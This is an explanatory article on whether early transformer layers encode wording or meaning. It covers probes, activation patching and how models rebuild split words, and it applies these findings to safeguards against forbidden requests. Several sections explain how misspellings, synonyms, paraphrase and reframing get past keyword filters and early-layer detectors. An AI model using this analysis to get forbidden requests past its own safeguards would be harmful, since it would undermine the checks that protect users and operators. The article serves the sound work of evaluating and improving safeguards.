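# Lexical and semantic content in the early layers of language models

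## How a model turns text into layers of vectors, and how researchers read them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer passes the text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer produces a vector (a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers) for every piece of the text. The vectors at the bottom of the stack record little more than which pieces the text contains, while those at the top hold enough information for the model to continue the text sensibly. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, have long asked where in the stack meaning appears. A common answer is that the early layers record wording and the later layers record meaning.

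That answer matters for safeguards, the components that inspect or alter an input to stop a harmful or forbidden request. Some safeguards read the text itself, and others read the model's vectors. People can word the same request in many ways, so a safeguard that responds only to wording will miss some versions. If the early layers hold only wording, a safeguard that reads those layers should have the same weakness.

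### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct cuts "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), while other models cut it differently. The first layers then have to join such pieces into words.

Next the model looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The lookup ignores context, so "current" gets the same vector in "electric current", "current account" and "ocean current", apart from any position information the model adds. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a measuring tool on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. If later layers hold different vectors for the three uses, the difference must come from the surrounding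 words.

A token's hidden state is the vector that the model holds for it after a given layer. Each layer updates this vector in two steps.

The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values using those weights. This is how the state for "current" can take in information from "ocean". The second step is a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually makes it much longer, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. *Understanding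 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and the feed-forward block as often transforming it or retrieving stored facts.

Both steps add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it. If hₙ stands for the hidden states after layer n, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the update is

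h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

so that hₙ equals the original embeddings h₀ plus everything that layers 1 to n have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It gives wording a route to every depth, because the embedding remains a term in the sum, although later layers can add vectors that swamp or cancel it. Context has only one way in, which is attention, so before layer 1 a token's vector holds nothing about its neighbours.

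In models that write text from left to right, such as Llama, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The last token's state is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, so many detectors read it. In BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words, each token attends to tokens on both sides.

Language models vary in their number of layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models, including the base version of BERT with 12 layers, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 and GPT-2 XL with 48. "Early layers" means roughly the first quarter, such as layers 1 to 3 of 12 or 1 to 8 of 32.

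### Four things a hidden state may hold

Whether a layer is "lexical or semantic" is at least four questions, because a hidden state may hold any of the following.

Token identity is which vocabulary entry appears at a given position. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) use "lexical information" to mean token identity, and they measure it by testing how well a simple classifier can identify the input token from its hidden state.

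Word identity is which dictionary word the text uses, whatever its form. Li and Subramani call this lexical identity and give the example of "walk" and "walked", two forms of one word. A state could record that the word is a form of "walk" without recording the exact token. It could also record the past tense, which "walked" shares with "jumped", without recording which word it is. Token identity and word identity together make up lexical content, the information about which words are present, apart from what they mean.

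Word meaning includes the sense in which a word is used. Older methods such as word2vec could not represent this because they assign each word a single fixed vector. Li (2022) points out in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* that "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb therefore get the same vector, somewhere between the two senses. Some papers call word meaning "lexical semantics", which is easy to confuse with lexical content.

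The meaning or intent of a whole text may not be found in any one word. In an experiment from *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), every message ends with the same sentences, in which the sender presents a finished birdhouse. Only the opening differs, and it shows whether the sender wants the work admired or criticised.

A single model could therefore look both semantic and lexical at the same layer. Its layer 5 might separate ocean currents from current accounts but hold no trace of what the writer is asking for. Researchers could then correctly say either that early layers hold meaning or that they do not, depending on which finding they report. A safeguard has to identify the purpose of a request, and evidence about word senses is only indirect evidence of whether a layer holds that purpose.

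### Four kinds of rewording

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that can look up personnel records but must not reveal a colleague's salary. The simplest safeguard is a keyword filter, which blocks any text that matches a list of words, phrases or character patterns. Here the list contains "salary", so the filter blocks a direct request such as "What is Dana's salary?"

Rewording is any change of wording that keeps the request the same. It comes in four kinds, and they go progressively deeper:

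- A spelling change ("What is Dana's sallary?") alters the tokens, though a reader still recognises the word.
- Synonym substitution ("What is Dana's pay?") swaps the word for another with nearly the same meaning.
- Paraphrase ("How much does Dana earn in a year?") recasts the sentence. No single word now means "salary"; the sentence as a whole does.
- Reframing puts the request inside a different task. The user asks for help with a draft budget and wants the line for Dana filled in. Even the literal meaning has changed, and what remains is the purpose.

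The filter stops the plain request but none of the other four. It also stops "When does my salary arrive this month?", which breaks no rule.

These kinds correspond fairly well to the four kinds of content. A safeguard that responds to word identity should still work when a word is misspelled, and one that responds to word meaning should also work when a word is replaced with a synonym. Only a safeguard that responds to the purpose of the whole text can be expected to handle all four. A guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, might do so if it learned to recognize the purpose of forbidden requests rather than their typical vocabulary.

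### Probes, and what they leave open

Researchers usually test what a hidden state holds with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. They run many texts through the model, save the hidden states at one layer, label each with the property of interest, and fit the classifier. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If a linear probe predicts well on new examples, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

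Kwon's birdhouse experiment shows how carefully a probe must be tested. It used 120 messages, with eight phrasings of each intent, and tested the probe only on phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that counted words scored 0.48 on those phrasings, no better than chance. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. In a control where the wording revealed the intent, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. The same early layer can therefore look perfect or mediocre at "reading intent", depending on whether the probe can succeed by recognizing words. A safeguard tested on prompts phrased like its training prompts would also look better at detecting intent than it is.

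Another check is the control task. The researcher gives every word a random label and trains a second probe on those labels. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. Li and Subramani found that linear probes identified English words with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, falling with depth, but selectivity stayed close to zero throughout. For inflection (tense, number and the like), selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. They concluded that surface correlations drove most of the early success in identifying words. The near-zero selectivity is a reason to be cautious about claims that the early layers group the forms of a word together. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they record the exact form, because a probe could learn any labelling, even a random one, from a state that identifies the exact form.

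Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may never use it, because a state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers often take a low probe score to mean that the property is absent. But the probe may be too weak to extract it.

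Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information a probe finds. One approach, amnesic probing, removes the direction the probe relies on from the hidden state and measures whether the model's output gets worse. If it does, the model was probably using the information, though the removal may have damaged something else. Even if the output doesn't get worse, the model could still be using a second copy of the information.

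Activation patching is the more common test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a network's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the hidden states. The model then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but swaps in the saved Eiffel Tower state at one layer and one token. If the model now answers "Paris", that state carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information lay elsewhere. Each swap tests only one layer and token, so researchers usually repeat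 the test across all of them.

A model can use much less of the information in its vectors than a probe can read from them. In Kwon's study, a probe could identify with perfect accuracy whether a sender wanted admiration, but the model held back unrequested feedback only about 65% of the time. Adding a vector closely related to the probe's direction at layer 30 of 36 raised that rate to 98%.

A safeguard detector that reads hidden states needs the information only to be available there, whether or not the model uses it, because the detector itself uses it. But the detector is also a probe and has the weaknesses of other probes, so it may have learned the vocabulary of its training examples.

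### Measuring a detector

Most safeguards more complex than a keyword filter score each message and block those that score above a threshold. Suppose a safeguard with a threshold of 0.55 scores nine messages to the staff chatbot. Four ask for a colleague's salary and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are harmless and score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the safeguard blocks, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks by mistake, here one of five, or 20%. A block rate is the share of any set of prompts that a safeguard blocks, so it equals recall on forbidden requests and the false-positive rate on harmless messages. Changing the threshold to block fewer harmless messages can also let more forbidden requests through. At 0.75, the safeguard blocks no harmless messages, but recall drops to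 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold. It is the chance that a random forbidden request scores above a random harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the forbidden request scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

A safeguard can have an AUROC better than guessing and still catch no harmful requests at its threshold. Suppose users reword the four requests and the scores fall to 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. Each request still scores higher than three of the five harmless messages, so AUROC is 0.60, but recall at the old threshold is zero. Deployed systems have to fix a strict threshold in advance. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set theirs so that each scoring safeguard would block 1% of a collection of 805 ordinary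 instructions.

### The layer-by-layer view of 2019

The idea that wording sits low in the stack and meaning high comes largely from studies of BERT. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes for ten properties of sentences at each of the 12 layers of BERT's base version. They concluded that the model holds surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Eight of the ten results, in percent correct:

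| Property (their grouping) | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (surface) | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words are present (surface) | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Disturbed word order (syntactic) | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense (semantic) | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject (semantic) | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
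| Number of the object (semantic) | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random (semantic) | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped (semantic) | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The results support the surface half of the claim well. Sentence length and word presence are easiest to read at layers 3 and 4 and become harder to read in later layers. Word presence probably scores low at layer 1 because the probes were applied to a special marker at the start of the input, which has to gather information about the rest of the sentence through attention.

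The evidence for the semantic half is weaker. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of work on BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) called the conclusion surprising because only one of the semantic tasks peaked at the last layer, while three peaked around the middle and then declined by about 4 points. The label "semantic" is also a problem, because English often marks tense and number in a word's ending, and the probe already reads tense with 82% accuracy from layer 1. None of the five tasks tests which sense a word has or what a writer wants.

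In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied the 24-layer version of BERT. They measured which layers a probe relied on when it could draw on all of them, and how much each added layer improved its score. On average, information appeared in the order in which older language software computed it: parts of speech, then phrase structure, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, which they attributed to shallow cues that are enough for the easy cases. Individual sentences could depart from the average order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the 12-layer version first classified Toronto as a city and changed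 this to a sports team only after working out its role in the sentence.

Later work has tended to repeat without qualification the view that early layers process surface form and later ones process meaning. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, cite both studies of BERT for this view and design a detector of harmful prompts around it. At each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful from safe prompts and measure how far the last token's state points in that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this measure stays near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8 and then climbs steadily.

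In their own comparison, a linear classifier that had only the wording to work with, because it read the embeddings before any layer had processed them, reached an average F1 (a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) of 79.0 over eight benchmarks. Their detector reached 86.3. The gap was widest on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, where the classifier scored 79.4 and the detector 95.8. The detector uses every layer at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the late layers, but it would be expected if disguising a prompt first defeats methods that rely on wording.

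### The argument about safeguards

Put together, these ideas yield a simple argument with three premises.

1. Early layers hold the wording of a text and little of its meaning.
2. A safeguard reacts to whatever is easy to read at the place where it looks.
3. Rewording changes the wording of a request and keeps its meaning.

This seems to imply that safeguards that read later layers will catch reworded requests that safeguards reading the text or the early layers will miss.

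The first premise is ambiguous because "meaning" can refer to the intent of a whole message or to the meaning of a word. The premise has some support for intent, though Kwon's result of 0.74 at layer 6 of 36 is well above chance. The 2019 studies barely tested it for word meaning. Rizwan and colleagues also warn that the shift from lexical to semantic content is not smooth.

The second premise concerns training. Rizwan and colleagues hypothesize a version of it, that methods built on the hidden states will tend to pick up token identity where it is easy to read. Training examples that vary the wording enough might prevent this. The third premise is true by definition, but only if "meaning" refers to the purpose of the request, since a reframed request keeps little else.

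"Reading the text" can also mean two very different things. A keyword filter checks only the characters, whereas a guard model passes the same characters through its own full stack of layers. By the argument's logic, a guard model therefore belongs with the safeguards that read late layers.

The weakest step is the claim about later layers. Even if early layers hold little information about meaning, later layers may still hold plenty about wording, because the running sum can carry it through to the last layers. A detector at layer 30 of 32 may therefore still learn the vocabulary of forbidden requests if that is enough to sort its training examples. Experiments could test this by giving the detector the same requests in plain and in reworded form.

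## How the first layers build words from pieces

A language model's input tokens are often not whole words. Tokenizers choose their pieces by how often strings of characters occur together, and they can split words in odd places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the Llama 2 7B tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

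To continue a text sensibly, a model has to combine word pieces into the words they spell, which researchers call detokenization. A left-to-right model can finish doing this only at a word's last token. That token isn't enough to identify the word, since "astern" could end "eastern" or "southeastern", so the model has to use attention to bring information from the earlier pieces into the state at that position.

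### Running the same word whole and split

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They number the layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

They used words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. "Table" is a single token for Llama 2, but one can also feed the model the pieces "ta" and "ble". The whole word then supplies a reference. If the model has put the pieces together, its state at "ble" should end up close to its state at "table". Busigin and Pinter call this closeness canonicity and measure it near the top of the stack, after layer 30:

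canonicity = cos(state at the last piece, state at the whole word)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Canonicity predicts whether the model will continue a split word as it would the whole word. In the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The result for a single word can depend on where it is split. After "ad" + "vanced" the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does for the whole word. After "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

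Both pieces affect the outcome, so Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one piece and differ in the other. Each pair has one word that the model reassembles well and one that it reassembles badly. They had more than 6,000 pairs of each kind:

| Shared piece | Reassembled well (canonicity) | Reassembled badly (canonicity) |
|---|---|---|
| The last, "or" | po + or, "poor" (0.91) | err + or, "error" (0.48) |
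| The first, "fo" | fo + lder, "folder" (0.94) | fo + od, "food" (0.51) |

"Poor" and "error" share their last piece, so the last position starts from the same embedding in both words, and any difference there must come from the earlier piece. "Folder" and "food" share their earlier piece instead, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last one.

### What attention and the MLP contribute

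The experiment itself is activation patching. Busigin and Pinter ran "po" + "or", saved the output of one component at the last position, and put it in place of the same component's output in a run on "err" + "or". They then measured how close the final result came to the whole word "poor":

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each term is a similarity to the state for "poor". A value of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means the "error" run ended up as close to that state as the successful split did.

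Swapping the output of attention in layer 1 raised average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits averaged 0.91, so the swap closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component did. The model's top prediction also matched the one for the whole source word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Swapping in an attention output from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

The effect is much stronger in split words than in ordinary two-word phrases. Attention moves information between neighbouring tokens in any text, so the effect could have been a general property of layer 1. To check, Busigin and Pinter made the same swap in phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both cases, the swap closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for phrases.

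Attention carries only a weak signal to the last position, and three attention heads account for most of it. The vectors these heads write have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Attention therefore carries a faint but specific trace of "po" to the last position, rather than the finished word "poor".

In the "folder" and "food" pairs, layer 1 attention produces nearly the same output for both words. Swapping that output closes 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of the layer 1 MLP closes 53%. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

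Other layers are involved besides layer 1. When Busigin and Pinter set layer 1's MLP output to zero at the last position, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, which is still far above the level of a failed split. Removing layer 0's MLP output caused a similar drop. Removing the output of any single MLP after layer 3 had little effect.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to build, though not many more. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter found that swapping the entire hidden state at the last piece first closes 80% of the gap at layer 2 for two-piece words and at layer 6 for six-piece words. Each middle piece picks up information about the first piece and passes it on. When the researchers corrupted all the middle positions at layer 2, canonicity fell by 9% for three-piece words and by 21% for five-piece words.

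They found the same division of labour between attention and MLP in all twelve models they tested. The depth varied with the way a model represents the order of its tokens:

| How the model represents position | Models (number of layers) | 80% layer, two pieces | 80% layer, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary: attention depends on the distance between tokens | six, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B (16–32) | 1–3 | 5–6 |
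| ALiBi: attention scores drop with distance | BLOOM 7B1 (30) | 5 | 17 |
| Learned: each position has its own vector, added to the embedding | five, including GPT-2 XL and OPT 6.7B (24–48) | 5–10 | 11–17 |

The split did not correspond to differences in model size, training data or tokenizer. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with direct access to distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, while the learned-position models must first identify that token. The table also suggests that detokenization is not always an early-layer process. In OPT 6.7B, even two-piece words take until layer 10 of 32, past the first quarter of the stack.

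*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) suggests how the process starts in the 12-layer version of GPT-2, which has learned positions. Using only the model's weights, the study splits the first layer's attention scores into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The token term has the form e₁We₂ᵀ, where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of the current and earlier token and W is a matrix computed from the head's weights. For the current token "iens", the vocabulary entry with the highest score in head 7 is "sap", which makes "sapiens", and the second is "Al", which makes "Aliens". This head's scores pick out pairs that are common in real text with an average AUROC of 0.88 across all current tokens. The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens.

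So the first layer is already set up to attend to the right partner, but that doesn't mean it has built the word. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3% of the gap by swapping the whole state after layer 1. Kamoda and colleagues say their analysis explains only part of detokenization, because a word that is already whole needs no partner and they don't know how the model switches off the preference for one.

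### Predicting whether a word will come together

If the outcome depends on the early layers, it should be detectable there. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple probe. They separately averaged the states of the most and least successful fifths of split words, then took the direction from one average to the other. They scored new words by how far their states pointed in that direction.

In Llama 2 7B at layer 2, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words inside Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the test left out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The probe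 predicts only whether the pieces will form their word, not which word they will form.

### The earlier account: an inner lexicon

Busigin and Pinter built on work by Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), who argued in *From Tokens to Words* that language models hold an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Most of the evidence in that paper also comes from Llama 2 7B.

The first experiment tested whether hidden states separate words from nonwords. It used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical endings at the end. A classifier labelled each state according to the four most similar states in its training set. Its accuracy was near chance in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32. Accuracy was only 61% when it used the state at the second-to-last token,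 so the classifier needed the complete word and wasn't just detecting pieces that often occur together.

Next they split whole words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the state at the last piece with every vector in the embedding table. By layer 15, the closest vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they misspelt words by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the figure was about 40%.

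Words that the tokenizer always splits, including most rare terms and many names, have no embedding of their own to compare with, and Busigin and Pinter's method cannot cover them. To test these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state of the last token into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word correctly 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, it failed with states from every layer.

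The vectors are good enough to serve as new vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues added thousands of them to Llama 2 7B as single tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and its overall accuracy at predicting Wikipedia text fell only slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9%. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) extends the method to parts of words, which models also seem to reassemble.

### Lookup or composition?

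The two accounts agree on the order. Kaplan and colleagues also found that attention from the last piece of a word to the earlier pieces is unusually strong in layers 1 and 2 and then drops, and that the MLPs contribute afterwards. The accounts differ on what the MLPs do.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the first layers build a word from its pieces by retrieving a stored word. The researchers compared the MLP outputs for misspelt words with the embedding table and found the intended word in at least one layer 70% of the time, usually a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. They then cancelled the MLP outputs that matched the word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. For split words such as "eat" + "ing", the share that could be recovered from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while cancelling random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The drop is partly built into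 the test, since removing whatever resembles a word makes the state resemble it less. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When asked for the capitals of countries whose names had been split, the model was right 88% of the time. This fell to 41% when the matching outputs were cancelled and to 74% when random ones were cancelled.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They reason that a lookup would show a threshold between not finding the entry and finding it.

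I put limited weight on that inference because the experiment scaled the MLP's output. Adding half of a stored vector would also move the state about halfway, even if the MLP had found that vector by strict lookup. A better test would vary the signal going into the MLP and check whether the output jumps.

The accounts are also closer than the words "lookup" and "composition" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and the model may store the same word in more than one layer. Their account doesn't easily explain why "ad" + "vanced" works and "advance" + "d" fails. If "advanced" has an entry, the model must be able to reach it from some splits but not others.

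### What happens to the pieces

The pieces of a word become harder to decode as the model combines them. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, to identify the token at a given position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. The researchers call this token erasure and interpret it as a sign of a process that turns groups of tokens into units of meaning.

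The footprint does not reliably identify individual words. The size of the drop between layers 1 and 9 was used to list the units in 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama 2 7B, 44.9% of the listed sequences were multi-token words or names, but the list contained less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the listed sequences were words or names.

Erasure complicates the claim that early layers record wording. At the last token of a split word, token identity fades as word identity forms. Both are lexical content, so the same layer can appear to lose lexical content when probed for exact tokens and to gain it when tested for whole words.

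### Why the layer depends on the measure

For a single model, Llama 2 7B, the studies give very different answers to the question of when a word appears:

| Test | Layer (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Swapping the attention output has its largest effect | 1 |
| Swapping the whole state closes 80% of the gap, two-piece words | 2 |
| The model can repeat a multi-token word from its last state | 5–7 |
| A classifier best separates words from nonwords | 13 |
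| The state is most often closest to the original word's embedding | 15 |

These results are compatible. A swap at layer 2 succeeds if the state contains enough information for the remaining 29 layers to complete the processing. The comparison with the embedding table is stricter because the state must already point in the same direction as one particular vector. A state could contain everything needed to identify "table" and still fail that comparison for another ten layers.

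A safeguard that reads layer 2 can't rely on later layers to finish building a word from its pieces, so its detector has to recognise the word in whatever form it takes in the layer 2 state.

### Odd splits and misspellings

Models still perform well when text is split into tokens in unusual places, with every letter kept. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the prompts of 20 benchmarks at random and found that Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance. When they split the prompts into single characters, it kept 90.8%. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% with random splits and 79.4% with single characters, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

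Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that early layers help explain why models can handle text split into single characters. They gave three models text split this way and checked whether the original tokens were among the five closest matches to any hidden state. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models.

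The results for Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, again show that how readable a token is at a layer differs from how useful it is there. Only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, and most of the rest appeared much later. Yet removing the recovered tokens from the early layers onward badly hurt the model's answers, while removing them only from the late layers made little difference.

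This robustness is weaker outside English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested random splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose text the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

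A misspelling is harder, because the letters are wrong. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "a young swan" for "cygnet", and inserted a stray character into an important word. Gemma 2 2B still got 86% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Gemma 2 27B got 95%. The researchers also looked for MLP neurons that respond more to misspelt words than to correct or merely split ones. In the larger Gemma 2 models, these neurons were most common in the first fifth of the layers. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, many were in the last fifth, and every model had many in between. Much of the repair therefore happens after the layers an early-layer detector would read.

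Recovery also doesn't remove every sign of the unusual input. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an oddly split word correctly 92% of the time. But it did little better than guessing, at 55.8%, when asked to pick out the misspelt word from a pair containing an oddly split word and a real misspelling.

The staff chatbot's model may well represent "sallary" as "salary" at some layer, so a detector that reads the hidden states could catch the misspelling where a keyword filter would miss it. The chance of this is modest in the first layers, which fits the low recall on altered spellings of a prompt-injection detector that reads only the first layer.

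Detokenization doesn't help with the other kinds of rewording. If a user asks for Dana's "pay" instead of "salary", the model has no broken word to repair, and recognizing "pay" doesn't by itself link it to "salary". "How much does Dana earn in a year?" is also made of ordinary whole words. To match it to the original question, a model has to relate the meanings of two sentences, and none of these experiments tested that.

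## A test that sets wording against meaning at every layer

Rizwan and colleagues compared whole sentences to find out whether a layer puts two sentences close together because they mean the same thing or because they share words. They couldn't tell from ordinary text, because people who mean the same thing tend to use the same words. So they chose sentences where the ones closer in wording were further apart in meaning.

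### How the test works

Each test item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the wording, and a distractor that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. An item for the staff chatbot might be:

- Anchor: "What is Dana's salary?"
- Paraphrase: "How much does Dana earn in a year?"
- Distractor: "What is Dana's surname?"

The researchers ran the sentences through a model and computed one vector per sentence at every layer. They tried two ways of doing this: averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, and taking only the last token's state. They then scaled each vector to length 1 and measured the straight-line distance between each pair. For vectors of length 1, this distance depends only on the cosine:

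d(x, y) = √(2 − 2 cos(x, y))

A layer passes the item if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

d(anchor, paraphrase) < min{d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)}

Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.80 with the paraphrase and 0.92 with the distractor. Its distance is √0.40, or about 0.63, to the paraphrase and √0.16, or 0.40, to the distractor. The distractor is closer, so the layer fails the test, whatever the third distance is.

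A layer's success rate is the share of items it passes. If the three distances came in random order, the right one would be smallest a third of the time, so the chance rate is 33%. A much lower rate means that the layer places the wrong sentences closest together because they share words.

Some safeguards, such as embedding-based blocklists, compare each new request with a stored list of forbidden ones. If such a safeguard used a layer that fails this item, it would rate the harmless question about Dana's surname as more similar to the forbidden request than a true rewording is. Any threshold that caught the rewording would also block the harmless question.

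### The sentences

The first of the two datasets, CounterFact, contains short factual prompts. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". Rizwan and colleagues built 25 triplets from each of 5,000 facts, for a total of 125,000 comparisons. These distractors name a different person, so a model can pass by tracking who the sentence is about.

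The second dataset is harder. For *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase captions of photographs, and two experts then corrected the paraphrases. The distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation in the caption, or swap two objects or two attributes. Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 of these items, without the photographs.

A swap can produce a distractor with exactly the same words as its anchor. For example, the anchor "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" has the distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". Before layer 1, the two sentences have the same average vector, because an average ignores order, so the distance between them is zero. The model can't pass the item until attention has brought some information about word order into the hidden states.

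Last-token vectors have a similar problem. If all three sentences end with a full stop, their last tokens start from the same embedding, so all three distances start at zero. Some of the failures in the first layers therefore come from reducing each sentence to one vector, and are weaker evidence about what the individual hidden states contain.

### Overlap errors at every depth

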